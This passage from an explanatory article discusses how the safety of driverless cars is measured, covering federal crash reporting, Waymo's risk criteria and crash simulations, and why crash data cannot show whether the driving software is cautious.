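NHTSA couldn't easily apply an average-rate standard to every company because it doesn't require them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend that it require mileage reports by month and location. They had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions by hand, a process they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They also warn that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't make a driverless car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive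 drivers.

Waymo agrees that its crash statistics don't show how safe is safe enough. Before it releases new software, it applies a different standard, "absence of unreasonable risk". It sorts possible hazards into categories, sets criteria for each and checks whether the evidence meets them. This is closer to a set of separate limits than to a single average, and it could catch a hazard such as a stopped school bus if someone had thought to list it. Someone still has to judge what level of each risk is unreasonable, and under this process the company does so first.

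Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Scenario tests like these cover deadly situations that a fleet might not meet in years of driving. They can't show how often new kinds of failure will occur, because each scenario comes from a crash that a human driver has already had.

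### Caution without a known objective

Crash reports and mileage show what the cars did but not what objective their software was maximizing, and companies don't publish those objectives. A low crash rate could come from an objective that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, from an ordinary average with a large crash penalty, or from a fixed limit on risk. In the following-distance example, a larger crash penalty and a lower risk level both lead to the wide gap, so the driving records would be identical.

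Much of the improvement may not come from caution. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. A car that sees in all directions, never drinks and keeps to the speed limit should have fewer of these crashes even if it accepts the same gaps in traffic as a human driver. Jang also finds that the share of crashes involving turns across oncoming traffic is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waiting for longer gaps would produce that result, but so would judging the gaps more accurately or choosing routes with fewer such turns.

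Separating these explanations would require data on how the cars drive when nothing goes wrong, such as the gaps they accept and how long they wait. An operator could also run the same software at two risk settings on the same streets and compare travel times, hard braking and near misses. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so comparing them would require fewer miles than comparing crashes, but someone would still have to show that near misses predict fatal crashes.
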